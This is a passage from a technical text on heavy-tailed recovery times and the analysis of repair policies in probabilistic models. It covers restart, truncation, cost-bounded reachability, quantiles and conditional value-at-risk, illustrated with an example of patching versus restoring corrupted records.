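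Only a quantity with no upper limit, such as the length of a repair job, can have a true heavy tail. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, study jobs interrupted by failures. After a failure, a system can *resume* the job where it stopped, *replace* it with a different job of the same kind, or *restart* the same job from the beginning. Their examples of restarting include a program that saved no intermediate results, a file transfer that discards partial data, and a dropped customer service call, after which the customer has to explain everything again.

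Suppose a repair job would take T hours without interruptions, where T is exponentially distributed with rate l, and interruptions arrive at rate b. An attempt at a job of length t succeeds only if no interruption arrives for t hours, which has probability e^(−bt). The expected total time for that job is (e^(bt) − 1)/b, not counting the time needed to restart after each interruption. If interruptions come every 15 hours on average, the expected time is about 14 hours for a 10-hour job, 96 hours for a 30-hour job, and nearly 12,000 hours for a 100-hour job.

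Long jobs are exponentially rare, but their total time grows exponentially, and the two effects combine into a power tail. For a long job, successful attempts begin at a rate of about b e^(−bt) per hour, so the chance that it is unfinished after x hours is about exp(−bx e^(−bt)). Averaging over job lengths and substituting s = e^(−bt) gives

P(X > x) ≈ (l/b) ∫₀¹ s^(l/b − 1) e^(−bxs) ds ≈ Γ(1 + l/b) / (bx)^(l/b)

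where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The exponent is l/b, the average time between interruptions divided by the average length of a job. Asmussen and colleagues prove a general form of this result for many other distributions. Averaging the expected totals in the same way gives a mean of 1/(l − b) if l is greater than b, and an infinite mean otherwise. For jobs that average 10 hours:

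| Average time between interruptions | Tail exponent | Mean total time | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 5 | 12.5 hours | Finite |
| 20 hours | 2 | 20 hours | Infinite |
| 15 hours | 1.5 | 30 hours | Infinite |
| 11 hours | 1.1 | 110 hours | Infinite |
| 10 hours | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

With interruptions every 15 hours, the formula gives about a 1.5% chance that the repair takes more than 300 hours, ten times the 30-hour mean. The formula is exact only in the limit, and a numerical calculation gives about 1.1%. An exponential recovery time with the same mean would exceed 300 hours only about once in 22,000 cases.

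If interruptions come every 10 hours instead, the formula's probability that a recovery takes longer than 300 hours rises only to 3.3%, although the mean goes from 30 hours to infinity. Most of the change in the mean therefore comes from recoveries far longer than 300 hours. An operator who gives up after two weeks might barely notice the difference.

An infinite variance also weakens the argument that costs even out over many incidents. For patching in the running example, the relative error in the total falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of incidents, so cutting it to a quarter takes 16 times as many incidents. With a tail exponent of 1.5, which gives an infinite variance, the error falls only as one over the cube root, and the same cut takes 64 times as many incidents.

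The problem in this example comes from restarting the identical job, because a long job stays long on every attempt. If the system instead resumes where it stopped, the total is T, with a mean of 10 hours. If it replaces the job with a fresh draw after each interruption, the mean is also 10 hours, because whatever job is running has the same chance of finishing in the next hour. According to Asmussen and colleagues, earlier work by Kulkarni and colleagues had shown that a finite Markov chain cannot represent the restart distribution.

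How heavy the tail of the total time X is depends on how the tails of the job lengths and the gaps between interruptions compare. Asmussen and colleagues show that if jobs and gaps have the same distribution, whatever it is, P(X > x) approaches 1/(μx), where 1/μ is their common mean. If job lengths have a power tail and the gaps are exponential, P(X > x) falls only like a negative power of log x, and the mean is infinite however rare the interruptions are. If job lengths are exponential and the gaps have a power tail, X still has a heavy tail, but it is much lighter and the mean is finite.

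A firm upper limit on job length removes the heavy tail. The 5-hour restore in the running example has a fixed length, so interruptions every 15 hours would raise its mean recovery time only to 5.9 hours and leave it with an exponential tail. A loose limit helps less. If no job exceeds 60 hours, the mean falls from 30 hours to 26, but in the long run the chance of still being down takes about 520 hours to halve.

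*Checkpoints*, or saved intermediate states, impose such a limit by dividing the job into short pieces. With a checkpoint every hour and interruptions every 15 hours, the 10-hour average rises only to about 10.3 hours. The regular spacing matters because random intervals between checkpoints can be arbitrarily long. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (Sodre, 2018) shows that the expected time to reach the next checkpoint is infinite if these intervals have a tail at least as heavy as the intervals between failures. For exponential intervals, this happens whenever failures are at least as frequent as checkpoints. A system that saves its work at random moments, every 10 hours on average, can therefore have an infinite expected recovery time if it also fails every 10 hours on average.

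Sodre also measures the long-run share of working time that counts towards finished jobs when a system handles one job after another. For the restarted 10-hour jobs with interruptions every 15 hours, the share is one third. With interruptions every 10 hours it is zero, even though every job eventually finishes.

Even a job of fixed length can have a long-tailed completion time if interruptions become more frequent during the outage. Asmussen, Ivanovs and Nielsen (2015), in *Time Inhomogeneity in Longest Gap and Longest Run Problems*, find that this happens whenever the interruption rate grows without limit. If the rate grows faster than log(t)/ℓ, where t is the time since the start and ℓ is the length of the job, there is a positive probability that the job never finishes. For a 10-hour job, that threshold is one interruption about every 2.2 hours at 100 hours from the start, and one about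 every 1.4 hours at 1,000 hours. A recovery whose own retries overload the system could plausibly follow this pattern.

### An uncertain chance of repair

The running example has two possible repair probabilities, 0.5 and 0.005. If the probability p can take any value between 0 and 1, including values arbitrarily close to 0, the tail can be heavy. The *Beta distribution* is a common way to describe such a probability. Beta(2, 8) has density 72p(1 − p)⁷ and a mean of 0.2. If the repair makes repeated independent attempts that each succeed with the same unknown p, the chance of needing more than n is

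P(X > n) = 72 ∫₀¹ p(1 − p)^(n+7) dp = 72 / ((8 + n)(9 + n))

which is a power tail with exponent 2. Adding these chances from n = 0 gives a sum that telescopes to 72/8 = 9, so the mean is 9 attempts. The variance is infinite. The chance of needing more than 100 attempts is 0.61%. If p were known to be exactly 0.2, the mean would be 5 attempts and the chance of exceeding 100 would be about 2 in 10 billion.

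The tail depends on how p is distributed near zero. For Beta(α, β) the tail exponent is α, because the density near p = 0 behaves like p^(α−1), and the mean is finite only if α exceeds 1. In a small trial, a single success can therefore determine whether the mean is finite. If all values of p are equally likely at the start, one success and seven failures give Beta(2, 8), for which the expected number of further attempts is finite, but eight failures and no success give Beta(1, 9), for which it is infinite.

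The same mechanism applies when an interrupted job has to restart. An attempt at a job of length t succeeds with probability e^(−bt), and if t is exponential with rate l, that probability follows a Beta(l/b, 1) distribution. In both cases, the difficulty is set at the start and stays the same for every retry.

The interpretation of the 0.61% depends on whether p varies between incidents. If it does, about six in a thousand incidents will need more than 100 attempts. If p is instead a single unknown property of the repair method, the 0.61% reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about p, and incidents will tend to be all slow or all quick to repair. One objection to the model is that no real repair has a success probability arbitrarily close to zero. If engineers can show that every kind of damage has at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of repair per attempt, the tail shrinks at least geometrically.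 But the slowest cases could still need an average of 1,000 attempts, and damage that nobody has anticipated may have a lower chance of repair.

### Damage that spreads during the repair

A long recovery can also happen without any hidden difficulty. Suppose one record is corrupted, and at each step either the agent repairs one record, with probability p, or the corruption spreads to one more, with probability 1 − p. The number of corrupted records follows a *random walk*, and recovery is complete when that number reaches zero.

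Let r be the probability of ever clearing one record and everything that spreads from it. Either the first step clears it, or there are now two records to clear, so

r = p + (1 − p)r²

The solutions are 1 and p/(1 − p), and r is the smaller of the two. Recovery is therefore certain if p is at least 1/2. At p = 0.49, about 3.9% of recoveries never finish.

The same reasoning gives the expected number of steps m. The first step always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it leaves two records, which take 2m steps on average:

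m = 1 + 2(1 − p)m, so m = 1/(2p − 1)

At p = 0.51, recovery takes 50 steps on average. At p = 0.5, recovery is still certain, but the mean is infinite. In this case, the chance that recovery takes more than n steps is about √(2/(πn)), a power tail with exponent 1/2. That chance is about 8% at 100 steps and 0.8% at 10,000.

When p is slightly above 0.5, the mean recovery time is finite, but few recoveries take close to that long. At p = 0.51, more than half finish in a single step, while about 1% take more than 1,000. The tail eventually declines geometrically, but this becomes clear only after several thousand steps. The mean is also very sensitive to p. If p is estimated at 0.51 with a margin of 0.01, the mean could be anywhere from 25 steps to infinity. To rely on the mean in this range, a modeller needs either a very precise measurement of p or a way to stop the spread, such as isolating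 the affected records before starting the repair.

### Restarting at a time limit

If a few recoveries take far too long, an obvious response is to impose a time limit and start again. Eliazar and Reuveni (2020), in *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart*, analyse this with a fixed limit τ, which they call *sharp restart*. They assume that each new attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution and that restarting costs nothing. To be unfinished at time nτ + u, the task must fail n complete attempts and then still be running u hours into the next one:

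P(X_restart > nτ + u) = P(X > τ)ⁿ × P(X > u)

The tail is then always geometric, even if the original tail was heavy. But the limit can make very long recoveries more likely if the original tail was lighter than the new one.

Whether restarting a task at a time limit helps depends on the *hazard rate*, the rate at which a task that is still running finishes. If the hazard rate falls over time, a task that has run for a long time is less likely to finish soon than a new one, and restarting at any limit improves both the mean and the tail. If it rises, restarting throws away progress and worsens both. If it rises and falls, restarting can improve one and worsen the other. According to Eliazar and Reuveni, restarting makes the far tail lighter if the average hazard rate before the limit is higher than the rate that the original task approaches in the long run.

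With very short limits, restarting shortens the mean if the hazard rate at the start exceeds 1 divided by the original mean, and makes the tail lighter if the rate at the start exceeds the long-run rate. Restarting can therefore improve one and worsen the other. Only one condition holds in each of two examples from Eliazar and Reuveni, which measure time in hours. In both, the hazard rate is constant for the first hour and then changes because another server takes over the task.

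- In one case the task finishes at a rate of 1 per hour during the first hour. After the handover the rate drops to zero and then climbs by 0.5 per hour each hour. A one-hour limit cuts the mean from 1.28 hours to 1. But the chance of taking more than 10 hours rises from about 6 in 10 billion to about 1 in 22,000.
- In the other case the rate is 0.5 per hour during the first hour and 2/t afterwards, where t is the time since the start, which gives a power tail with exponent 2. A one-hour limit raises the mean from 1.39 hours to 2, but cuts the chance of taking more than 20 hours from 0.15% to about 0.005%.

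Whoever sets the limit has to decide which of the two matters. In the first case, the risk becomes many times higher, but the increase may not matter in practice because even the higher risk is small. In the second, an operator who can't tolerate a 20-hour outage might well accept an extra 36 minutes on average.

The independence assumption is the weak point when applying these results to recovery. In the running example, restarting the patching doesn't change whether the damage is shallow or deep, so a time limit followed by more patching achieves nothing. Suppose instead that the difficulty came from the attempt, perhaps because the agent had settled on a wrong diagnosis, and that each clean start had an independent 99% chance of being an easy case. An 8-hour limit would then reduce the mean from 3.98 hours to 2.08, and recoveries of 100 hours would practically never happen. Before relying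 on a time limit, a designer needs evidence that a failed attempt doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed.

### How a cut-off changes the answer

To compute a mean with a standard model checker, a modeller usually needs a finite number of states, so any unbounded backlog or job length must be capped. This *truncation* makes all moments of X finite, as long as recovery remains certain. If a moment was infinite in the original model, the cut-off determines its computed value.

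If the corruption in the random walk stops spreading once it has reached N records, the mean recovery time is 2N steps at p = 0.5 and 50(1 − (0.49/0.51)^N) steps at p = 0.51.

| Largest backlog N | Mean at p = 0.51 | Mean at p = 0.50 | Mean at p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5 | 20 | 24.6 |
| 100 | 49.1 | 200 | about 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 2,000 | about 10¹⁹ |
| No limit | 50 | Infinite | Infinite |

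At N = 10, the systems in the three columns look similar. Sound solution methods, which bound a mean from above and below, don't help here because they bound the mean of the truncated model. The truncated model also gives a recovery probability of 1 at p = 0.49, but without the limit almost 4% of recoveries never finish.

A cut-off can dominate the mean even when it affects almost no cases. For the restarted jobs with an average length of 10 hours and interruptions every 10 hours, the true mean total time is infinite. If the modeller limits job length to C hours, the mean becomes exactly C hours. A limit of 100 hours changes only 1 job in 22,000 and gives a mean of 100 hours, while a limit of 1,000 hours gives a mean of 1,000 hours.

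The most direct check is to solve the model again with a much larger cut-off. The mean probably reflects the system if it settles down, as in the p = 0.51 column, but it reflects the cut-off if the two grow in proportion. Slower growth can indicate the tail exponent, a. If the modeller stops counting each recovery at M hours, the mean grows like M^(1−a) when a is below 1 and like log M when a = 1.

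Each quantity needs its own check, because the mean can settle while the variance keeps growing. With the Beta(2, 8) repair probability, counting at most M attempts gives these figures:

| Most attempts counted, M | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.33 | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.93 | 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.99 | 28.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.00 | 38.3 |

Doubling the cut-off from 10,000 would change the standard deviation by only a few per cent, which a modeller could easily mistake for convergence. Multiplying the cut-off by ten or a hundred makes the trend clearer. The same problem affects simulations that stop after a fixed number of steps and outage records that end before the system has recovered.

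Measuring how much of the mean comes from rare cases also helps. With the 100-hour limit on job length, the 0.67% of jobs longer than 50 hours account for about 60% of the mean. A result that depends so heavily on jobs near the limit deserves little confidence, even before anyone tries a second limit.

Truncating the model affects the chance of recovering within a fixed budget much less than it affects the mean recovery time. Starting from one corrupted record, the backlog can't exceed n + 1 records within n steps, so a model that allows up to n + 1 records gives the exact probability of recovery within n steps, whether the mean is 50 steps or infinite.

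## The chance of recovering within a budget, and the quantile

Many promises about recovery set a deadline, for example that a service will be back within ten hours in at least 98 cases out of 100. Such a promise puts a lower bound on the budget probability, P(X ≤ B). Computer scientists call this probability *cost-bounded reachability*, because it is the chance of reaching the recovered set before the accumulated cost exceeds B. It is well defined even when the mean of X is infinite.

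### Writing the bound

Probabilistic temporal logics express a deadline by combining a probability operator, P, with an "until" operator, U, that carries a cost limit. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, write a U≤r b for the runs that reach a state satisfying b at an accumulated cost of at most r, and pass only through states satisfying a on the way. The ten-hour promise becomes

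P≥0.98 (true U≤10 recovered)

The word "true" places no condition on the states along the way. Replacing it with a condition such as "no further records lost" would require the recovery to avoid a second harm. As with the expected-reward operator R, the formula holds only if every policy meets the threshold. Ummels and Baier also use an existential form, ∃P, which holds if at least one policy meets it.

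In the running example, patching recovers within ten hours with probability 98.95% and restoring always does, so the formula holds. With a threshold of 0.99, the formula fails because patching falls below the threshold, but the existential form still holds because restoring meets it. The limit applies to cost, not to the number of steps, so the modeller can treat the 5-hour restore as a single step instead of splitting it into one-hour steps, which the time-bounded R operator required.

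Runs that never recover need no special convention here, because they simply fail to meet the budget. This makes the measure harder to game than the conditional and partial expectations, both of which gave their best scores to an agent that tried one patch and then gave up:

| Behaviour | Mean cost | P(X ≤ 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 5 | 100% |
| Patch until it works | 3.98 | 98.95% |
| Patch, deep damage beyond repair | Infinite | 98.90% |
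| Patch once, then give up | Infinite | 49.5% |

### Solving one budget level at a time

The traditional way to compute P(X ≤ B) is to *unfold* the model by adding the cost spent so far to the state, so that "deep damage after 3 hours" and "deep damage after 4 hours" become different states. P(X ≤ B) is then an ordinary probability of reaching a target. But the unfolded model can be up to B times as large as the original, and a model checker may run out of memory before it starts to calculate.

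The alternative is to leave the model alone and solve it repeatedly, once for each amount of budget. Let p(s, b) be the best chance of recovering from state s with b units of budget left. It is 1 in the recovered set, and an action that costs more than b contributes nothing. Otherwise

p(s, b) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′, b − c(s, a))

The right-hand side refers only to smaller budgets if every action has a positive cost, so the calculation starts at b = 0 and works upwards. For the running example, it gives:

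| Hours left | Shallow damage | Deep damage | Start, by patching | Start, by restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50% | 49.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.00% | 74.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1.49% | 86.6% | 0 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 1.99% | 92.8% | 0 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 2.48% | 95.9% | 100% |

With four hours left, for example, the value for shallow damage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.9375, where 0.875 is the value with three hours left. The best repair changes between the last two rows, from patching with a 4-hour budget to restoring with a 5-hour budget.

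*Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm that also handles steps with no cost. The algorithm first splits each cost above one into a chain of unit costs. For budget 0, it computes the chance of reaching the target through zero-cost steps alone. For each further unit of budget, it copies the previous level's results to the points where a run has just used one unit, then applies ordinary value iteration to the zero-cost steps until the values settle. Each level depends on the previous one only through the copied values, so the program needs no more states than it would for the mean.

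Their tests included communication protocols and a randomised agreement protocol, with budgets in the hundreds or thousands:

| Model | Budget | States when unfolded | States without unfolding | Time to solve by levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff protocol, 7 hosts | 229 | 44.7 million | 206,000 | 6 seconds |
| Retransmission protocol, 32 frames | 347 | 122 million | 0.6 million | 13 seconds |
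| Shared-channel protocol, backoff limit 2 | 3,695 | 191 million | 96,000 | 23 seconds |
| Agreement protocol, 4 processes | 7,793 | Over 30 minutes to unfold | 80,000 | 222 seconds |

Hahn and Hartmanns also describe two variants that first compress the model so that every remaining step costs one unit. In the last row, compression by eliminating states reduced the time from 222 seconds to about 18 but increased memory use from 85 megabytes to 384. It ran out of memory on the largest models.

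Solving for a budget of 10 also gives the answers for budgets 0 to 9 with no extra computation. For a Markov chain, those answers are the distribution of X up to 10. For an MDP, the corresponding curve is the distribution under a single policy, as Hahn and Hartmanns describe it, only if the policy is given the budget in advance. In the running example, the best chance of recovery is 92.8% within 4 hours, by patching, and 100% within 5 hours, by restoring, so no single way of repairing the service achieves both.

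For a fixed budget of B, the calculation runs through exactly B levels, so if every step has a positive cost, it avoids the stopping problem that makes simple value iteration understate the mean. The problem returns when the user wants the whole curve without naming a budget. Hahn and Hartmanns' program stops when a level changes no value by more than one in a million. If every remaining repair succeeded only once in ten million attempts, the program would stop immediately, even though recovery was eventually certain.

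### Why the policy has to track the cost already spent

A table with one action per state is enough to optimize the mean, but the best action for meeting a deadline can also depend on how much of the budget remains. Suppose the ten hours run from the moment of harm, and the agent is equally likely to notice the corruption at once or after six hours. If it notices at once, restoring is certain to meet the deadline. If it notices after six hours, restoring is certain to miss the deadline, but patching has a 92.8% chance of meeting it. Always restoring succeeds 50% of the time and always patching 95.9%, while choosing by the time left succeeds 96.4% of the time. The service and its records are in the same state in both cases, so a policy that ignores the time left can't treat them differently.

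Hahn and Hartmanns quote a theorem that there is always a best policy that depends only on the current state and the cost so far, and never randomises. In their small example, the best chance of success is 25% with a budget of 0, 40% with 1 and 52% with 2. The best policy repeats an action that can be retried at a cost, then switches to a riskier one when the budget is nearly gone. The two-try repair example of Baier and colleagues needed randomisation only because the policy had to meet a second goal as well as the deadline.

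Engineers who install such a policy therefore need a table with one action for each combination of state and remaining budget. They also need a clock that keeps running through any failure during the repair, because an agent that restarts and loses its record of the hours spent will follow the wrong row.

### The quantile

We can also fix a probability p and ask how large the budget must be to recover with at least that probability. The answer is the quantile at level p, the smallest B for which P(X ≤ B) ≥ p. Ummels and Baier write this question with the cost limit left blank, as in P≥0.99 (true U≤? recovered). They learned from colleagues who build operating systems that this form was more natural. In one of their examples, the quantile is the energy a computing platform needs at the start to have more than a 98% chance of completing all its tasks.

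Quantiles and budget probabilities carry the same information. A budget B is enough at level p exactly when the quantile at that level is at most B. When there is a choice of policy, the existential query gives the smallest budget that the best policy needs, and the universal query gives a budget that suffices whichever policy is running:

| Level | Patching | Restoring | Best policy | Any policy |
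|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 99% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 99.5% | 139 | 5 | 5 | 139 |
| 99.9% | 460 | 5 | 5 | 460 |

The patching column jumps from 11 hours at the 99% level to 139 at 99.5%. Up to about 99%, the quantile mostly reflects how quickly the agent repairs shallow damage. Beyond that it reflects deep damage, so near that level a small error in the model can change the quantile a lot. If 1.1% of cases were deep instead of 1%, the 99% quantile would rise from 11 hours to 20, and if 2% were deep it would rise to 139. A quantile estimated from recovery records therefore needs a confidence bound.

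A quantile can be finite even when some harms are irreversible. If deep damage is beyond repair, the mean is infinite, but the agent still recovers from 98.9% of harms within 10 hours. The 99% quantile is infinite because the chance of recovery approaches 99% as the time limit grows but never reaches it. A quantile specification is still useful for such a system as long as its level is below the probability of ever recovering.

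Unlike means, quantiles don't add. If two independent incidents are each patched, the 99% quantile of recovery time is 11 hours for each incident but 140 hours for their total. About 1% of incidents are deep cases, too few to affect the 99% quantile for one incident, but about 2% of pairs include at least one, which is enough to raise the quantile for the total. So if an operator splits a time limit between two teams and each team meets its share with 99% probability, the whole recovery may still exceed the limit more than 1% of the time.

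### Finding the quantile

Ummels and Baier give a polynomial-time method for the extreme levels, where recovery must happen with probability 1 or merely be possible. It resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths and needs no value iteration. Recovered states start with the value 0. The algorithm then repeatedly takes the smallest value r that it has not yet processed, finds the states from which some action is certain to lead to states already valued at r or less, and gives each such state the value r plus the state's own cost.

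Ummels and Baier attach costs to states, so in the running example "restoring" has to become a state that costs 5. The algorithm gives that state the value 5 and passes the value back to the start. It never reaches the shallow and deep states, because no patch is certain to work. The smallest budget that guarantees recovery is therefore 5 hours. If recovery only has to be possible, the smallest budget is 1 hour, since the first patch might succeed.

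For levels in between, they compute the best probability for budgets of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first that reaches the level. This search would never end if no budget reached the level, so they first compute the probability of ever recovering. They prove that if the level is below that probability, the quantile can't exceed a certain limit, so the search must end. The limit grows exponentially with the number of states, and so does the worst-case running time.

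Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, give a similar limit that holds for every policy when recovery is certain:

B = k × ⌈S × (ln(1/(1 − p)) / q^S + 1)⌉

where k is the largest cost of a single step, S is the number of states and q is the smallest transition probability. For the running example at the 99% level, k is 5, S is 4 and q is 0.005, so B is about 147 billion hours. The true answer for patching is 11. A binary search over the whole range would take fewer than 40 questions, but a question about a budget of billions of hours is expensive. Doubling the budget until it suffices is more sensible, and reaches 16 hours after five tries.

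Markov chains have a faster method because there are no choices to make. If each step costs 0 or 1, a run that costs 2r must pass through some state at cost r, so

P(cost 2r from s to the target) = Σ over t of P(cost r from s to t) × P(cost r from t to the target)

Here the sums run over the states that a run can be in when it has spent r and is about to incur another cost. Each application doubles the budget, so nine are enough to reach 512 hours. The running time is *pseudo-polynomial*: it is polynomial in the numerical values of the costs but not in the number of digits needed to write them. Measuring the 5-hour restore in milliseconds would add only seven digits to the number, but the program would have to treat it as 18 million unit steps.

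Their paper left open the case where the specification demands recovery with probability at least p under every policy, and p equals the worst policy's chance of ever recovering. In an example with about six states, they show that changing a single probability can make the quantile arbitrarily large, so the number of states and the size of the costs don't limit it.

### How hard the problem is

Haase and Kiefer studied the yes-or-no question of whether the cost stays within a budget with at least a given probability. They proved that computing quantiles and answering this question are equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

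| Model | Difficulty of the question |
|---|---|
| Markov chain without cycles | PP-complete |
| Any Markov chain | PosSLP-hard, solvable in PSPACE |
| MDP without cycles | PSPACE-complete |
| Any MDP | EXP-complete |

PP is a class of problems that includes all of NP, and EXP-complete means that every general algorithm needs exponential time on some inputs. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit outputs a positive number, which is difficult because a small circuit can produce a number with an enormous number of digits. Recovery models usually contain cycles because they allow retries, so the second and fourth rows usually apply.

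The first row is the most surprising, since such a chain has neither choices nor loops. With 50 separate repairs, each needed with probability 1/2 and each with its own cost, finding the chance of staying within budget means counting how many of the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations cost no more than B. If the costs are long, unrelated numbers, almost every combination has a different total.

If each repair takes a whole number of hours up to 100, the totals reach at most 5,000, and the level-by-level method solves the same problem with about 250,000 values. The hardness therefore comes from large budgets expressed in fine units, and a modeller can often avoid it by using coarser ones. Rounding every cost up to the next unit never lowers the total, so the computed probability of staying within budget is never too high, and a promise proved with it remains valid.

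Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains*, avoid discrete levels. Their motivating example is a drone whose distribution of energy use per flight has two peaks, and few flights use the average of 7.51 units. For a Markov chain, they compute the mean of X, of X² and of further powers by solving one system of linear equations for each. They then fit a mixture of Erlang distributions, which are sums of exponential waiting times, to these means and read P(X ≤ B) from the fitted curve. This works for costs that aren't whole numbers.

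The method's approximation error is bounded, but for a tail bound the error must be small compared with the failure probability the specification allows. An error of one percentage point may be harmless when the required level is 80%, but it makes a 99% requirement impossible to check. The running example would be a hard test, because the difference between 11 hours and 139 hours depends on half a percentage point.

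### Minimising the quantile

If a designer wants the policy with the smallest quantile, the usual method of working backwards from the target fails. After one failed patch, the 99% quantile of the remaining time is 7 hours for shallow damage and 919 hours for deep damage. Substituting these into the Bellman equation gives 1 + 0.495 × 7 + 0.00995 × 919, or about 13.6 hours, but the 99% quantile from the start is 11 hours. The quantile at the start depends on the whole distribution of the remaining time in each later state, so a single number per state isn't enough.

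Xia and Pan (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, solve a series of budget problems instead. For costs, the method starts with any policy and computes its quantile, λ. It then takes the next possible cost below λ and finds the policy most likely to stay within it. If that probability reaches the required level, the new policy has a smaller quantile and replaces the old one. If not, no policy has a smaller quantile, and the search ends.

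At the 90% level in the running example, the method might start with restoring, which has a quantile of 5 hours. Patching gives the best chance of finishing within 4 hours, 92.8%, so the method switches to patching. The best chance of finishing within 3 hours is 86.6%, below 90%, so it stops there. At the 99% level, it might start with patching, which has a quantile of 11 hours. Restoring always finishes within 10 hours, so the method switches to restoring. It then stops because no policy finishes within 4 hours 99% of the time.

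Xia and Pan prove that the method converges to the best policy for costs accumulated over a fixed number of steps. Recovery can last indefinitely, but each round of the search involves only costs up to λ, so a fixed number of steps is enough if every step costs at least one unit. To solve each budget problem, they add the remaining budget to the state, as the earlier argument about memory requires. They report that their method is faster than an existing one based on value iteration.

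### Several budgets at once

A specification may need more than one budget, for the same cost or for different ones. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies requirements of the form "cost 1 stays within B₁ with probability at least p₁, and cost 2 stays within B₂ with probability at least p₂". In one of its examples, a journey must arrive within a time limit in 95% of cases and keep fuel consumption below a threshold in half of all cases.

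Even in a very simple model, randomisation can be the only way to meet a specification. Suppose the specification for the running example demands recovery within 4 hours in 85% of cases and within 10 hours in 99%. Patching achieves 92.8% and 98.95%, just missing the second target. Restoring achieves 0% and 100%, missing the first. An agent that restores in a randomly chosen 6% of incidents and patches in the rest achieves 87.3% and 99.02%, which meets both targets. Any share between about 4.6% and 8.4% would work. However, an operator may struggle to explain to a customer why their service got the slow repair, and a specification that only randomisation can satisfy may deserve a second look.

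Each requirement in such a query applies separately. Suppose recovery takes at most ten hours in 99% of cases and loses at most a set amount of data in 99% of cases. The two limits might fail in different cases, so both are guaranteed to hold in only 98% of cases. A writer who wants both to hold in 99% of cases has to set the requirement on their joint probability.

Randour and colleagues give an algorithm for non-negative costs that takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the query, so it suits large models with short queries. They prove that the general problem with several costs is undecidable if costs can also be negative, for instance because an insurer refunds part of the loss during recovery. This means that no algorithm can answer every such query.

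The level-by-level idea extends to several costs by replacing the row of budgets with a grid. With up to 10 hours and up to 20 units of money, there are 11 × 21 = 231 combinations to solve, each on the original model. In *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2020) developed a memory-efficient algorithm for models with several kinds of cost. They also argue that decision makers need more detailed pictures of the results than the usual trade-off curves. For recovery, a map could show the chance of success for each amount of time and money left, and an operator could consult it halfway through a repair.

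The number of combinations multiplies with each added cost. In *Maximal Cost-Bounded Reachability Probability on Continuous-Time Markov Decision Processes*, Fu (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for models in which each step takes an exponentially distributed time and costs accrue at a constant rate while the system stays in a state. A policy that depends on the current state and the costs so far is again enough, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of costs. For models that use exact clocks instead of random delays, Hahn and Hartmanns note that bounds on elapsed time remain decidable, but general bounds on a cost whose rate varies from state to state do not.

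### What happens beyond the threshold

A budget probability counts how many recoveries overrun, and doesn't measure by how much. The quantile has the same limitation. The table shows the effect of making deep repairs slower in the running example:

| Average deep repair | P(X ≤ 10) | 99% quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 98.95% | 11 | 3.98 |
| 2,000 hours | 98.91% | 14 | 21.98 |
| 20,000 hours | 98.90% | 17 | 201.98 |
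| Never succeeds | 98.90% | Infinite | Infinite |

When deep repairs take ten times as long, the 99% quantile rises from 11 hours to 14. When they take a hundred times as long, and so average more than two years, the quantile rises only to 17 hours. The chance of meeting a ten-hour budget barely changes. A supplier whose contract specified only that chance could let the worst 1% of recoveries take arbitrarily long and still comply.

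The insensitivity also affects which policy looks best. Suppose the agent notices the damage six hours into a ten-hour budget, and the chance of deep damage has by then grown to 10%. Restoring would take five hours and miss the deadline by one. Patching meets the deadline with probability 84.6%, so a policy that maximises the budget probability patches and overwrites the backup, even though patching now takes 21.8 hours on average and has a 6% chance of taking more than 100.

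Once a run has exceeded the budget, every action scores zero. Suppose the agent has kept a safe copy of the backup and ten patches have failed. Restoring would end the outage in five more hours, whereas continuing to patch until a patch works would take another 182 hours on average. Both actions score zero, so the one the model checker returns depends on how it breaks ties.

When policies are equally likely to finish within the budget, breaking ties by expected cost can shorten the average recovery. With the safe copy and a ten-hour budget, both restoring at once and patching five times before restoring are certain to finish in time. Restoring at once takes 5 hours, while patching first takes 2.17 hours on average. The policy with the lowest average time patches up to eight times and averages 2.12 hours, but it overruns the ten-hour budget in 1.3% of cases. Guaranteeing the deadline therefore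 adds only about three minutes to the average recovery. Haase and Kiefer mention work by Bruyère and colleagues on policies that must keep both the expected cost and the maximum cost below given limits.

Tie-breaking doesn't help with the gamble described above, because patching and restoring aren't tied there. A second, later deadline would help, such as requiring recovery within 24 hours in 99.9% of cases, but recoveries that miss the last deadline could still take any amount of time. Conditional value-at-risk avoids this problem because it averages the cost of the worst cases, so every additional hour in the tail raises it.

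## Conditional value-at-risk, the average cost of the worst cases

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level t is the average cost over the worst fraction t of outcomes. The quantile is the cost at which those outcomes begin.

### Averaging exactly the worst 1%

If costs vary continuously, CVaR is the average of everything above the quantile. Recovery times in the running example come in whole hours, so the outcomes above a given hour rarely add up to exactly 1%. For patching, the 99% quantile is 11 hours. Recoveries longer than that make up 0.9947% of the total and average 201.4 hours. The missing 0.0053% has to come from recoveries that take exactly 11 hours, so the definition splits that group and counts only part of it:

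CVaR_t(X) = (1/t) × [ P(X > v) × E[X | X > v] + (t − P(X > v)) × v ]

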